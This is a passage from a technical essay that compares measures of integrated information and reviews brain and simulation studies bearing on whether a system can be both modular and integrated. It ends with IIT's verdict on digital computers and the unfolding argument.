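$$\varphi^R = I(X_{t-\tau};X_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{2} I(M^k_{t-\tau};M^k_t) + \min_{i,j} I(M^i_{t-\tau};M^j_t)$$

The first two terms compare how well the whole predicts its own future with how well the parts predict theirs. Without the last term, the result can be negative. Suppose unit A keeps whatever state it starts in and unit B copies A. The pair carries one bit from each step to the next, but so do A and B individually, which gives 1 − 2 = −1. The last term adds back the bit that was subtracted twice, bringing the result to zero.

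Mediano ran 1,500 simulations that differed only in the phase lag, a setting that controls how readily the oscillators synchronise. At each moment, each of the eight communities counted as ON if its oscillators were in step and OFF if they weren't, and Φ<sup>R</sup> measured integration among these readings. Φ<sup>R</sup> was zero when the communities were always out of step. It peaked sharply when they kept moving in and out of synchrony, which researchers call "metastable" behaviour, and fell when they were always synchronised.

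So Φ<sup>R</sup> went from zero to its maximum and back with no change in modularity. This is consistent with the result for the rewired rings, where the wiring changed and the coupling strength stayed the same. But it means a comparison between two architectures can depend on the settings you run them at. A modular network near its best setting might well have a higher Φ<sup>R</sup> than a non-modular one that has locked into synchrony.

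Φ<sup>R</sup> also depended on the time interval. It was low over short intervals, where each community's own state was enough to predict its future, and rose over longer ones, where the combination of communities mattered more. When Mediano simulated recording errors by flipping 5% of the readings at random, the measured integration fell by about 70%.

### Where modules and hubs score best

Other simulations seem to favour modules. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* (Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues, 2016) simulated activity on wiring maps of the nervous systems of worms, cats, macaques and humans. These maps have both modules and hubs, which are regions with unusually many connections. The hubs connect densely to one another, forming a "rich club".

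Their measure, functional complexity, looks at the correlation between every pair of regions. If all the regions are independent, the correlations are all near zero. If the whole network is synchronised, they are all near one. Functional complexity is high when the correlations are spread evenly over the whole range. With the range divided into *m* bins, and *p*<sub>μ</sub> the share of pairs in bin μ,

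$$C = 1 - \frac{m}{2(m-1)}\sum_{\mu=1}^{m}\left|p_\mu - \frac{1}{m}\right|$$

For all four species, the real wiring scored higher than versions in which the researchers had scrambled either the modules or the hubs. They then removed the connections between rich-club hubs and compared the drop in score with the drops from 100,000 random removals of the same number of other connections. In the worm and the macaque, no random removal lowered the score as much. In the cat, 1.5% of random removals did, and in the human, 22% did, so the human result is weak.

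Zamora-López and colleagues also built artificial networks of 256 nodes in four modules, with an average of 24 connections per node. The score peaked when 19 of these were inside the module and five outside, at a modularity (Q) of 0.50. With fewer outside connections, the modules were too separate, and with more, the whole network synchronised too easily. The best network had modules within modules, and most of its long-range connections ran through hubs. It scored 0.57, against 0.48 for a similar network without hubs.

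The researchers argue that modules and hubs raise functional complexity, but they say nobody has yet shown how complexity relates to a network's ability to integrate information. The result still seems to favor a workspace design, and the researchers point out that workspace theorists had already proposed interconnected hubs as the place where the brain combines information.

They make the same complaint about an older result. In the 1990s Tononi, Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure called neural complexity, intended to be high in networks that combine specialised parts with integration. Tononi and Sporns then started with random networks, kept those with the highest neural complexity, rewired them slightly and repeated the process. The resulting networks had interconnected modules but no hubs.

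In Tononi's 2004 search for the highest Φ, by contrast, separate modules did badly. The two searches reached different architectures because they maximised different quantities.

### Why the measures disagree

Neural complexity considers every way of dividing a network of *n* units in two. It takes the average mutual information between the two sides for each size of the smaller part, and adds up the averages:

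$$C_N = \sum_{k=1}^{n/2} \left\langle I(X_k;\, X - X_k)\right\rangle$$

*X*<sub>k</sub> is a group of *k* units, *X* − *X*<sub>k</sub> is the rest of the network, and the angle brackets mean an average over all groups of that size.

Suppose a network has four units in two independent pairs, and the units in each pair always match. Separating one unit from the other three splits a pair, so there is one bit of mutual information across that division. Of the six possible groups of two, four split both pairs and give two bits, while the other two are the pairs themselves and give none. The average is 1.33, so neural complexity is 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 bits. But the weakest cut, which runs between the pairs, has a value of zero because the network consists of two completely separate modules. Neural complexity barely reflects this separation.

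In *The Global Dynamical Complexity of the Human Brain Network*, Arsiwalla and Verschure (2016) also avoid searching for the weakest cut, by comparing the whole network with its individual nodes. This is the finest possible partition and always gives the highest value. They simulated a map of the human cortex with 998 regions and about 28,000 connections, and found that it integrated more information than a randomly rewired version. Toker and Sommer found that random rewiring raised integration, so the two studies seem to have opposite results.

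Both can be right because the finest partition counts all the interdependence in a network, including interdependence within modules. Two separate pairs of the imperfect copying units from the earlier example would score about 0.75 bits on this measure, even though no information passes between the pairs. Arsiwalla and Verschure also used only one randomised network. Their measure rises as activity approaches the point where it becomes unstable, so the real map may have scored higher partly because it was closer to that point.

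| Measure | What it compares | Effect of a weak boundary between modules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact φs | Causal power before and after the weakest directional cut | Large fall |
| Main-complex Φ | What the whole and its parts reveal about their last states, at the weakest cut | Fall, or a smaller main complex |
| Geometric integrated information | Predictions with and without influence across the weakest division | Large fall |
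| Φ<sup>R</sup> | Predictions by the whole and by two parts, corrected for shared information | Large fall |
| Finest-partition Φ | The whole and its single nodes | Small |
| Neural complexity | Average mutual information over all divisions | Small |
| Functional complexity | Spread of correlations between pairs | Can raise it |

The relevant measures for IIT are those based on the weakest cut, and all of them show that weak boundaries lower integration. The apparent support for modules comes from measures that don't involve finding that cut.

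Two measures of integrated information can give very different values for the same small network. The hand-designed maze agent from Joshi and colleagues had a main-complex Φ of 1.68 bits but a finest-partition value of 5.06 bits. Among Edlund and colleagues' agents, fitness had a correlation of 0.94 with main-complex Φ and 0.78 with the finest-partition value, so the two measures also rank agents differently.

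The better proxies can still be badly wrong about φs. Suppose unit A turns ON or OFF at random at every step, and B copies A's last state. B has no effect on A, so the pair's φs is zero. But main-complex Φ, geometric integrated information and Φ<sup>R</sup> are all 1 bit, because A's state predicts B's next state and B's own state doesn't. These proxies therefore can't distinguish a higher-order monitor that only reads the rest of the system from one that also affects it.

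These proxies can also err in the other direction. If a network happens to stay in one state for a whole recording, its activity contains no information and all of the proxies are zero. Its φs may still be positive, because φs also depends on states that the network never visited.

### A workspace with a transfer-entropy Φ

None of these simulations has the competition and broadcasting of a workspace. In the working paper *Mind and Consciousness II*, Tavares (2026) sets out a way to measure Φ in a model that has both. Its modules and its workspace are Hopfield networks, which store patterns of activity and tend to settle into the stored pattern closest to their current state. Modules compete to influence the workspace, and the workspace sends feedback to the modules. Ignition happens when the workspace settles into one of its stored patterns and stays there.

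Tavares builds Φ from transfer entropy, which measures how much one part's present state improves your prediction of another part's next state:

$$TE(A \to B) = H(B_{t+1}\mid B_t) - H(B_{t+1}\mid B_t, A_t)$$

*H* is the uncertainty that remains once you know whatever follows the vertical bar. Tavares adds a backward version, which measures how much you can learn about B's previous state from A's present one, and sums both quantities in both directions. The central hypothesis is that Φ will peak during ignition. Tavares describes how to test this but gives no simulated values of Φ. In a numerical example with made-up data, Tavares calculates a transfer entropy of 0.019 bits, but uses some probabilities that don't add up to one and leaves the final Φ blank.

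The choice of cut is a bigger problem. To avoid searching for the weakest cut, Tavares assumes that it separates all the modules from the workspace, and acknowledges that this needs checking. The assumption seems unlikely to hold in a model where modules communicate only through the workspace, because cutting off a single module severs only that module's links to the workspace, while the assumed cut severs every module's links. In the earlier example with three modules and four workspace units, cutting off one module would sever only a third of the possible connections that the assumed cut would sever.

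This Φ also counts one-way influence. For the random unit A and its copy B, it is 2 bits because it counts the same signal twice, forward from A and backward from B.

The hypothesis about ignition may fail even on Tavares's own measure. Transfer entropy counts only what the sender adds to a prediction made from the receiver's own past. Once a workspace has settled into a stored pattern, its present state predicts its next state well, and the modules add little to that prediction. Φ might therefore peak while the workspace is still settling and fall once ignition is complete. Mediano's oscillators showed a similar pattern, with a peak at the transition and low values in the ordered state. Tavares proposes checking whether Φ is highest near the transition, which would be the most informative part of the test.

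### Synergy in trained networks

Unlike the oscillators, trained networks often have a real division of labour. Researchers have studied these trained networks with measures of synergy, the joint information on which Griffith based an alternative to φs.

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks solving multiple tasks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on a variety of tasks. Synergy among the neurons increased as the networks learned more diverse tasks, and the most synergistic neurons were especially important for tasks that combined several sources of information. When the researchers randomly switched neurons off during training, the networks became more redundant and more robust. Training a network on several tasks therefore doesn't have to make its activity more segregated, at least when the tasks share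 the same neurons.

*A Brain-Like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez et al., 2026) reports a related pattern in large language models. The middle layers showed the most synergy, while the early and late layers were more redundant. Untrained models didn't have this pattern, and disabling the synergistic components damaged performance disproportionately.

However, a network's activity can be synergistic even when its φs is zero. For example, a unit might turn ON when exactly one of its two inputs is ON. If the inputs are random, neither alone helps predict the unit's state, but together they determine it, so the whole bit of information is synergistic. If the unit sends nothing back to its inputs, the three units together have a φs of zero.

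## Evidence from brains

The human brain has specialised parts, and nearly everyone agrees that it is conscious, so it may already combine what these theories require. *Uncovering Intrinsic Modular Organization of Spontaneous Brain Activity in Humans* reports that activity in people at rest forms modules that match well-known brain functions, with a few core regions connecting them. Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito (2015) note in *The modular and integrative functional architecture of the human brain* that imaging studies consistently find this arrangement, but that it is unclear how discrete the modules' functions are.

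On a map, the brain looks a lot like a workspace design, but it is harder to tell whether its modules belong to one highly integrated system. Nobody has calculated φs for a brain, so researchers infer the answer from its anatomy, recordings of its activity, and what happens when people lose consciousness.

### A modular cerebellum and an integrated cortex

IIT's best-known argument from anatomy, which Tononi used against Aaronson, is that losing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness because its modules barely interact. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2015) write that people without a cerebellum have slurred speech and an unsteady gait but don't complain of being less conscious. The parts of the cortex, by contrast, are specialised but interact quickly and effectively. If this is right, the cortex is already both functionally modular and highly integrated.

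McFadden (2023), in *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, objects that the claim about the cerebellum rests on toy networks of 12 elements in three modules. Tononi's 2004 model had 24 elements, which is little better. The real cerebellum also has four pairs of nuclei that exchange signals with sites inside and outside it. McFadden says there is no evidence that even a proxy for Φ would be low there. McFadden defends a rival theory, in which consciousness is the brain's electromagnetic field, but this objection doesn't depend on it.

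McFadden's other, weaker objection concerns a 2023 paper in which Tononi and colleagues allow that groups of neurons in the cerebellum might form small complexes of their own. McFadden doesn't see how these groups could avoid overlapping with the main complex, since the cortex is connected to nearly all brain regions. But complexes overlap only if they share units. The three complexes in Marshall and colleagues' eight-unit network were connected to one another and still counted as separate. The cerebellum could likewise exchange signals with the cortex and remain outside the main complex, provided the connections between them were weak enough compared with those inside the cortex.

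The cerebellum doesn't favour IIT over workspace theory either. McFadden quotes Baars and colleagues making almost the same point, that the cerebellum's clusters can run independently while any part of the cortex and thalamus can interact with any other.

### Two-way connections in the mouse brain

In *Bidirectionally connected cores in a mouse connectome*, Kitazono, Aoki and Oizumi (2022) searched a map of connections in a whole mouse brain, including the cerebellum, for groups of regions with strong connections in both directions.

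For each way of dividing a group into two parts, Kitazono and colleagues added up the connection weights in each direction and took the smaller total as the division's score. If the connections from A to B total 3 and those from B to A total 1, the division scores 1. The group's own score is the lowest over all its divisions, which measures how hard the group is to separate. A group is a complex if it scores higher than every larger group that contains it. Unlike IIT's complexes, these can be nested, with the strongest core innermost.

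The researchers cut the network at its weakest point, then cut each piece at its own weakest point, until only single regions remained. They proved that every complex must appear among the pieces, so they didn't have to check every possible group, which would take far too long in a large network.

The strongest cores in the mouse map consisted of regions such as the isocortex (most of the cortex), the thalamus and the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex. The cores left out the cerebellum, which you can't exclude just by looking for a missing return path, because every region in the map has connections both to and from the rest. When Kitazono and colleagues ignored the direction of connections, the cores no longer matched the regions that probably matter for consciousness.

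This partly answers McFadden. The cerebellum is not cleanly separate, but its two-way connections seem too weak to make it part of the central core. The result also shows that areas of cortex with different functions can belong to the same strongly connected core. However, the scores depend only on connection weights, so they don't account for noise or degeneracy. IIT also corrects for the size of a cut, but Kitazono and colleagues don't, so one poorly connected region can determine the score of a large group.

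About 200 million fibres connect the two hemispheres of the human brain through the corpus callosum. Tononi and Koch predict that if you gradually weakened these fibres, one experience would suddenly split into two when the φ of the whole brain fell below that of each hemisphere. They think this happens in split-brain patients when surgeons cut the fibres.

McFadden points to newer studies in which split-brain patients can respond with either hand to something on either side of their visual field, which suggests that their consciousness stays unified. But indirect connections between the hemispheres survive the surgery, and McFadden acknowledges that it isn't clear what IIT predicts in that case. Without values of φ, we can't use the theory to determine how much connection is enough for unified consciousness.

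### Modularity in awareness and under anaesthesia

The anatomy of an adult brain changes slowly, but the modularity of its activity can change within seconds. Godwin, Barry and Marois (2015), in *Breakdown of the brain's functional network modularity with awareness*, scanned 24 people while they looked for a grey disc that appeared for 33 milliseconds. A ring shown just before or after the disc sometimes kept people from noticing it. Twelve seconds later, participants said whether they had seen the disc and how confident they were. The researchers used only the confident answers.

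When people saw the disc, their brain networks were less modular because activity in different modules became more strongly correlated. No single area or network stood out. Marois told Vanderbilt University that consciousness "appears to break down the modularity of these networks".

That may be too strong, since modularity fell but the modules didn't disappear. A workspace theorist would expect much the same result, because broadcasting should link modules that otherwise work separately. The correlations also can't show which regions influenced which. A brief rise in alertness might affect many regions at once, making their activity more similar even if they exchanged no more information.

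Kim, Hudetz and colleagues (2018) compared modularity with a proxy for Φ in *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography*. They reanalysed EEG recordings of electrical activity at the scalp from 19 healthy volunteers, ten of whom had received ketamine and nine propofol followed by isoflurane. They drew 600 random sets of eight channels, found the weakest division of each set into two parts, and averaged the results. Like Φ<sup>R</sup>, their proxy compares predictions from the whole set with predictions from its two parts.

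They also linked channels whose rhythms had a consistent timing relationship and counted the modules in the resulting network. The number of modules correlated with Φ at −0.87 in the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second) and at −0.78 in both the theta band (4 to 8) and the beta band (13 to 25). The correlation was not significant in the slower delta band or the faster gamma band.

These are strong correlations, but they seem to rest on only eight points, one for each of the four states in each experiment. The number of modules is also different from Q, because a network can have many barely distinct modules or a few almost separate ones.

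A bigger problem is that total connectivity wasn't held constant. Kim and colleagues kept only links above a certain strength. If an anaesthetic weakens connections everywhere, more links fall below the threshold and the network breaks into more pieces. Φ would probably fall too, even if the drug didn't specifically affect the boundaries between modules. Toker and Sommer avoided this problem in their simulated rings by moving connections without removing any, but experimenters can't rearrange the connections in a volunteer's brain.

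Kim and colleagues' Φ also did not reliably track consciousness. Under both anaesthetic regimens, it fell in the alpha band but rose in the delta, theta and gamma bands. In deep anaesthesia, when the EEG alternates between bursts of activity and near silence, Φ was close to zero in the silent periods, but during bursts it was at least as high as in people who were awake. The researchers suggest that the brain may be integrated during a burst without having the variety of activity that consciousness needs. That is plausible, but it means their Φ misses something important.

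Disturbing the brain gives better evidence about causes than watching it does. Researchers can send a magnetic pulse into the cortex from outside the head and record how the resulting activity spreads. As Tononi and Koch describe, the response in conscious people is widespread and varies from place to place. In deep sleep, under anaesthesia or in a vegetative state, the response either stays local or spreads in a stereotyped way.

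The perturbational complexity index measures how hard it is to compress a recording of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. It was high in every conscious person tested by the time Tononi and Koch wrote, as you would expect if parts of the cortex respond differently but still affect one another. However, calculating the index doesn't require finding the minimum partition, so it can't be used to identify which regions belong to the complex.

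### A workspace of gateways and broadcasters

In *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) used tools derived from IIT to look for a workspace in the brain. They distinguish redundancy, the information that two sources share, from synergy, the information available only when the sources are combined. In their example of eyesight, you can still see most of the scene with one eye closed because that information is redundant, but you lose stereo depth perception, which is synergistic because it depends on comparing the two views.

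They applied this idea to resting brain scans from 100 people, divided into 454 regions. For each pair of regions, they calculated how well past activity predicted future activity. If *X* and *Y* are the two regions' past states and *X*′ and *Y*′ their future states, then

$$\text{Syn} = I(X,Y;X',Y') - \max\{I(X;X',Y'),\ I(Y;X',Y')\}$$

Synergy is the information that two regions' pasts provide together beyond what the more informative past provides alone. Each region's past provides some information about its own future and some about the other's, and redundancy is the smallest of these four amounts.

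Luppi and colleagues ranked the regions by their total synergy and again by their total redundancy. Regions that ranked higher for synergy made up the workspace. To find out what those regions do, they used the participation coefficient, which shows how widely a region's connections are spread over different modules:

$$P_i = 1-\sum_s\left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

Here *k*<sub>i</sub> is the total strength of region *i*'s connections, and *k*<sub>is</sub> is the strength of those that go to module *s*. The study used eight modules. A region that connects to only one module scores 0, and one that connects equally to all eight scores 0.875.

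Luppi and colleagues ranked the workspace regions twice, by how widely their synergistic connections were spread and by how widely their redundant connections were spread. They classified a region as a **gateway** if its synergy rank was higher, because a gateway should combine different information from many modules. They classified it as a **broadcaster** if its redundancy rank was higher, because a broadcaster should give many modules the same information.

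Most gateways were in the default mode network, a set of regions involved in memory and thoughts about oneself. Most broadcasters were in the executive control network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex, toward the sides of the front of the brain. Workspace theorists had already proposed that this area broadcasts information.

This match is encouraging, but the study didn't observe any broadcasting. Two regions can share information because one sends it to the other or because both receive it from a third. The synergy formula can also find synergy between regions that never interact. Suppose each of two such regions has a past that provides one bit about its own future. Together they provide two bits and either alone provides one, so the formula gives them one bit of synergy. Some regions might therefore look like part of the workspace merely because their own activity is predictable.

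Luppi and colleagues then examined what happens when people lose consciousness, using scans of 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and of 22 patients with long-term disorders of consciousness after severe brain injuries. For each pair of regions they calculated Φ<sup>R</sup>, the proxy Mediano used for oscillators, which is never positive for regions that don't interact. They looked for changes that appeared both in the patients and under anaesthesia, and that reversed when the volunteers woke up.

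All the consistent losses of integration were between gateways in the default mode network, particularly between the front and back of the brain. Integration increased in the lateral prefrontal cortex, although this result depended on the details of the analysis. Luppi and colleagues suggest that people lose consciousness when the gateways to the workspace break down, so that the workspace can no longer integrate what the modules send.

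The result depended heavily on the choice of measure. With an older version of Φ, which lacks the correction for redundancy, there were no shared losses, only increases. There is a good reason for the correction, but it would be reassuring to see the same result with a measure that didn't need it.

### Does this reconcile the two theories?

Luppi and colleagues think IIT and workspace theory address different aspects of consciousness. In workspace theory, integration is a step toward broadcasting, while IIT identifies consciousness with integration but doesn't specify an architecture. Their proposed design accommodates both, because modules send information through gateways into a workspace that integrates it, and broadcasters send the result back to the modules.

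This is the closest that brain research has come to finding both organisations in one system. But a pair of regions can be integrated without the whole brain being integrated. For example, two completely separate hemispheres could contain many pairs with a high Φ<sup>R</sup>. Luppi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the integration of the whole brain and that their measure comes from the 2008 version of IIT. Like the other proxies, their measure can be positive even when influence runs only one way.

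Even if we accept the measure, the design mostly has an integrated core with modules around it. The modules' internal connections are mainly redundant, and the study does not show that the modules belong to the same complex as the workspace.

The reconciliation also doesn't resolve the central disagreement, because for IIT broadcasting matters only if the connections that carry it help make the system irreducible. Gateways lost integration while broadcasters didn't, which is awkward for theorists who give the lateral prefrontal cortex the leading role. Luppi and colleagues caution that scanning people at rest may make the default mode network look more important than it is, and that some of the anaesthetised volunteers may have been dreaming.

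### Searching for the complex in people

In *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep*, Onoda and Akama (2024) tried to identify the human complex directly by applying Kitazono and colleagues' method to brain scans of 957 people at rest and during seven tasks. They divided the cortex into 100 regions and estimated one region's influence on another by testing whether the first region's past activity helped to predict the second's future activity, after accounting for the other regions.

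Thirty-five regions belonged to the complex unusually often in all eight conditions. They included parts of the prefrontal, parietal and visual cortex, and some areas involved in movement and touch. The inferior parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, belonged to it most often. So the complex, if that is what it was, contained areas with very different functions and extended from the front of the brain to the back.

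The result depended heavily on how Onoda and Akama divided the brain. The similarity between conditions was 0.845 with 100 regions, 0.437 with 210 regions and 0.371 with 17 networks. With the 17 networks, the common complex was in the default mode network instead. Onoda and Akama preferred the 100-region version because they expected the basis of consciousness to be stable across tasks, but that expectation isn't independent evidence that they had found it. When they reduced the number of scans per second, the similarity was about 0.4 for all three versions.

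To study sleep, Onoda and Akama used another data set with 33 people and sorted the scanning sessions into mostly awake, mostly very light sleep, and mostly the next stage of sleep. At the original scanning rate, no group had a complex that resembled the earlier one, and integrated information didn't change with sleep. After they interpolated extra time points, the complex in the mostly awake group correlated weakly (0.19) with the earlier one, and the correlation disappeared in sleep. Geometric integrated information, the proxy that Toker and Sommer used, also fell in the deeper of the two sleep groups.

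Onoda and Akama see this as support for IIT. But the fall was about as large outside the complex as inside it (0.70 and 0.65), and the 35 regions inside had no more integrated information than an equal number of regions outside. If these regions were the complex, they should have differed from the regions outside.

*Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness* (Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method for finding cores to scans of 352 people from the same large project. The analysis included 32 regions below the cortex and estimated the influence between two regions at a time. The strongest cores were again mostly cortical, but this time were mainly associated with basic sensation and movement. This fits poorly with a workspace, which should depend on areas that combine information from several senses.

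Taguchi and colleagues also compared their cores with the effects of stimulating the brain through implanted electrodes. Regions in strong cores tended to be the ones where stimulation changed what people perceived, but the team had too little data for a statistically robust result.

Both studies put the core mainly in the cortex and found that it included specialised areas. They differ on which areas are central, even though they used overlapping methods and data from the same project. I wouldn't put much weight on any one map of the human complex until different ways of dividing the brain and estimating influence produce the same map.

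### Front or back?

The location matters because supporters of the two theories focus on different parts of the brain. IIT's supporters emphasise a "hot zone" in the posterior cortex, where they expect densely connected, grid-like networks to have a high Φ. Workspace theorists emphasise the long-range connections of the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

There is evidence for both the back and the front of the brain. Onoda and Akama cite an earlier search of electrical recordings from macaques, in which the complex was towards the back. In Kim and colleagues' study, channels at the back of the head contributed most to alpha-band Φ when people were awake. But the complex Onoda and Akama found in their own study included much of the prefrontal cortex, and some studies of perception also suggest that the front of the brain is involved.

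In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of both theories, published a test involving 256 people who looked at images for different lengths of time. IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible, but the researchers didn't find this. Workspace theorists had predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, and this was mostly absent. The prefrontal cortex also carried only some of the information about what people saw. The missing synchrony is a problem for the idea of an integrated posterior complex, but synchrony isn't the same thing as φs, and units can influence one another without being active in step.

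IIT could still be correct even if its prediction about the location of consciousness in the brain is wrong. Tononi and Koch say the basis of consciousness might be "anterior or posterior", provided that it has the highest φ among overlapping systems. An experiment comparing the front and back of the brain can therefore show where conscious contents appear without showing whether the same system is both integrated and modular.

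The two organisations may also be in different parts of the brain. A lattice at the back may form the complex, while a frontoparietal workspace selects information, holds it and makes it available for speech and action. Tononi and Koch say that simulated loops can leave a complex and return to it without becoming part of it. A person's workspace could then strongly affect their experience while remaining outside the physical system that has the experience. IIT could accept this, but most workspace theorists wouldn't, because the broadcast would no longer make information conscious.

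The complex could include both the workspace and the back of the cortex if the long-range connections between front and back are strong enough compared with the local connections at the back. If they are too weak, adding the prefrontal cortex would lower φs, just as adding a loosely connected unit does in a small network.

The answer might change from moment to moment. Tononi and Koch expect the complex to grow, shrink and move as conditions change, and Godwin and colleagues found that activity in different modules becomes more closely linked when someone notices a target. When someone gazes at a blank wall, their complex might be confined to the back of the brain, then expand to include the workspace when they start planning how to repaint it.

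## Digital hardware and the gap between function and physical structure

In a brain, the cells that implement a workspace are also the physical units that IIT would evaluate. In a computer, the physical units are transistors, and the workspace's neurons are simulated. If you run Connor and Shanahan's workspace model on a laptop, its 1,600 workspace neurons are numbers that the processor reads from memory, updates and writes back.

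IIT evaluates a computer's transistors because they are the parts that physically affect one another. The integration it requires is "physical, not merely functional", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which presents IIT's side, adds that a simulation has no causal structure of its own because it is virtual. Under IIT, a computer would probably divide into many small parts, whatever software it ran.

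Workspace software therefore doesn't determine a computer's φs. The limits that follow from Connor and Shanahan's wiring apply to a machine physically wired that way, not to a laptop that simulates one.

### A computer that imitates four units

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) designed a computer small enough to analyse and compared it with the system it simulates. The simulated system has four ON/OFF units, P, Q, R and S, while the computer has 117. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, a later research proposal by four of the same researchers, also describes the comparison.

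The computer has a separate part for each stage. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulation. Other registers hold the program, which encodes the target's transition table. A full table for a deterministic system of four units has 16 rows of four bits, or 64 bits. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, uses the current state to select the next state from the table. Buffer units hold the result until a clock lets the data registers change.

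This takes eight updates. The data registers stay the same until the end, when they show the state that the target reached in a single update. Apart from the difference in speed, the two systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

Under IIT, the target's four units form one complex with a high Φ for its size, whereas the computer as a whole has a φs of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. This result holds across the system's states.

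The researchers then replaced the target with four units, W, X, Y and Z, that follow Rule 110. Under this rule, a unit turns ON if it or its right-hand neighbour was ON, unless the unit and both its neighbours were ON. The new target had a substantially different causal structure from the old one, but the computer's complexes stayed small and simple. Loading a different program changes the registers' contents but not the wiring.

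Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience. This conclusion assumes that IIT is true, whereas their narrower finding that the two systems have the same function but different values of φs depends only on the calculation.

### Why the computer breaks up

The whole computer's φs of zero is the less informative result, because a single part that sends signals but receives none is enough to cause it. For example, if nothing else in the computer alters the clock, any set containing both the clock and the parts it drives has a φs of zero. The same is true of program registers that the computer reads but never rewrites.

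The 24 small complexes show that there is no large complex among the remaining units, even when the clock and the program are left out. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, central components through which most causal influence has to pass. In the computer, the register P′ can affect Q′ only through circuits that also serve the other registers, so its influence competes with everything else that passes through them. A narrow hub had a similar effect in the six-unit bottleneck network, and weak links split the six-unit modular network into pairs.

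The modules responsible are parts of the hardware. The target has no significant modules, while the computer that imitates it is modular because its designers separated storage, program and processing. A program's modularity is separate from its computer's, so a modular program doesn't have to run on hardware this divided.

Marshall and colleagues argue that the result holds for larger computers, because the design could be extended to simulate any system and would still have the features that fragment the computer. That is plausible for this design, but they haven't calculated φs for a commercial processor, which has many more parallel routes. An exact calculation would be infeasible without shortcuts, because even 117 units have about 1.7 × 10<sup>35</sup> subsets, each with its own cuts to search. Bottlenecks made the small computer tractable, so the machines that researchers can analyse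 most easily are also the most likely to have low φs.

### Would a coarser description help?

Engineers usually describe a computer at a coarser grain than single logic gates. Suppose you treat P′ and the circuits that update it as one macro unit, do the same for Q′, R′ and S′, and count eight updates as one time step. If you hold the program fixed, these four macro units follow the same transition table as P, Q, R and S in the target system.

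In IIT, Marshall and colleagues allow a group of units to count as a macro unit only if it has integrated cause–effect power of its own. Otherwise, they argue, you could build an integrated whole out of components that lack integration. In the computer, the groups that meet this requirement don't match the groups that play the roles of P, Q, R and S. This may be because the four registers share a multiplexer and a program, and no simulated unit has its own block of circuitry. The bottlenecks also remain at coarser grains.

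So IIT's conclusion about the computer depends on the rule for macro units as well as on the wiring. Without that rule, the computer could have the target's φs whenever it ran the right program and lose it when someone loaded another. Defenders of IIT would find that absurd because the physical machine is the same in both cases, but a functionalist would find it natural, since functionalists think that mental states depend on what a system does.

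### Three ways to count eight coins

Albantakis and colleagues use a smaller example than a computer, comparing three versions of an electronic tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. Each version has three internal ON/OFF units, which have eight possible joint states. A coin moves the system to its next state, and without a coin the state doesn't change.

All three systems start at 000 and move to 100 and then 010, but they can then go through the remaining states in different orders. In state 100, the first two systems both have a φs of 2 ibits. The first has six distinctions and a Φ of 21.01, while the second has fewer distinctions and relations and a Φ of only 3.64. The third has a φs of zero and splits into three small complexes, because its unit A affects B and C but neither affects A.

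An ordinary binary counter has this kind of one-way structure. Its first unit flips with every coin counted, its second flips if the first was ON, and its third flips if the first two were both ON. The units are specialised, counting ones, twos and fours respectively, and the counter works perfectly. But it has no integration, because no later unit affects an earlier one.

The tollbooths behave the same outwardly, and if you numbered each system's states from 0 to 7 and watched the numbers change, you still couldn't tell them apart. To distinguish them, you would have to set individual units yourself and see which others responded. A functional description can therefore include every step of a process without determining φs.

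These values don't hold under the 2026 revision, which gives all three tollbooths a φs of zero because they are deterministic. Marshall and colleagues plan to add randomness to both the target and the computer in future comparisons. A little noise should restore the difference between the tollbooths, since it wouldn't create the missing connections from B and C back to A.

### The unfolding argument

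Under IIT, two systems can behave identically even though only one of them is conscious, which raises the question of how anyone could check. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this question into an objection known as the unfolding argument. It relies on a mathematical fact that IIT's developers had already used.

A recurrent network is one whose signals can return to where they started. Its state at time *t*, written *h*<sub>t</sub>, depends on its previous state and its current input *x*<sub>t</sub>:

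$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

You can write the state after three steps without a loop:

$$h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$$

In the first version, a single network repeatedly applies the rule *f* to its own state. In the second, three copies of the network each apply the rule once and pass the result on. For example, a single unit that remembers its state and flips it at each button press can turn a light on and off. A chain of three XOR gates can do the same, at least for the first three time steps, because each gate combines the previous gate's output with one more reading of the button. The single unit affects itself and can have a φs above zero, but the chain has no feedback, so its φs is zero.

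Oizumi and colleagues gave a larger example in 2014. They matched a strongly integrated system with a feed-forward one that produced the same outputs over at least four time steps, for 9<sup>4</sup> (6,561) input states. Tononi and Koch add that the feed-forward version generally needs many more units and that the equivalence holds only up to a maximum number of steps. They conclude from the theory that a feed-forward network could behave like a person for a limited time yet be a "zombie", with no experience.

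Doerig and colleagues see the same fact as a problem for IIT. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people say and do, such as pressing a button when they see a disc. An unfolded copy of a person's brain would press the button at the same moments. If its reports count as evidence of consciousness, they contradict IIT. If they don't, it is unclear why anyone's reports should count in favour of IIT. According to *When philosophical nuance matters*, supporters of the argument conclude that theories tying consciousness to causal structure are either false or outside the scope of science.

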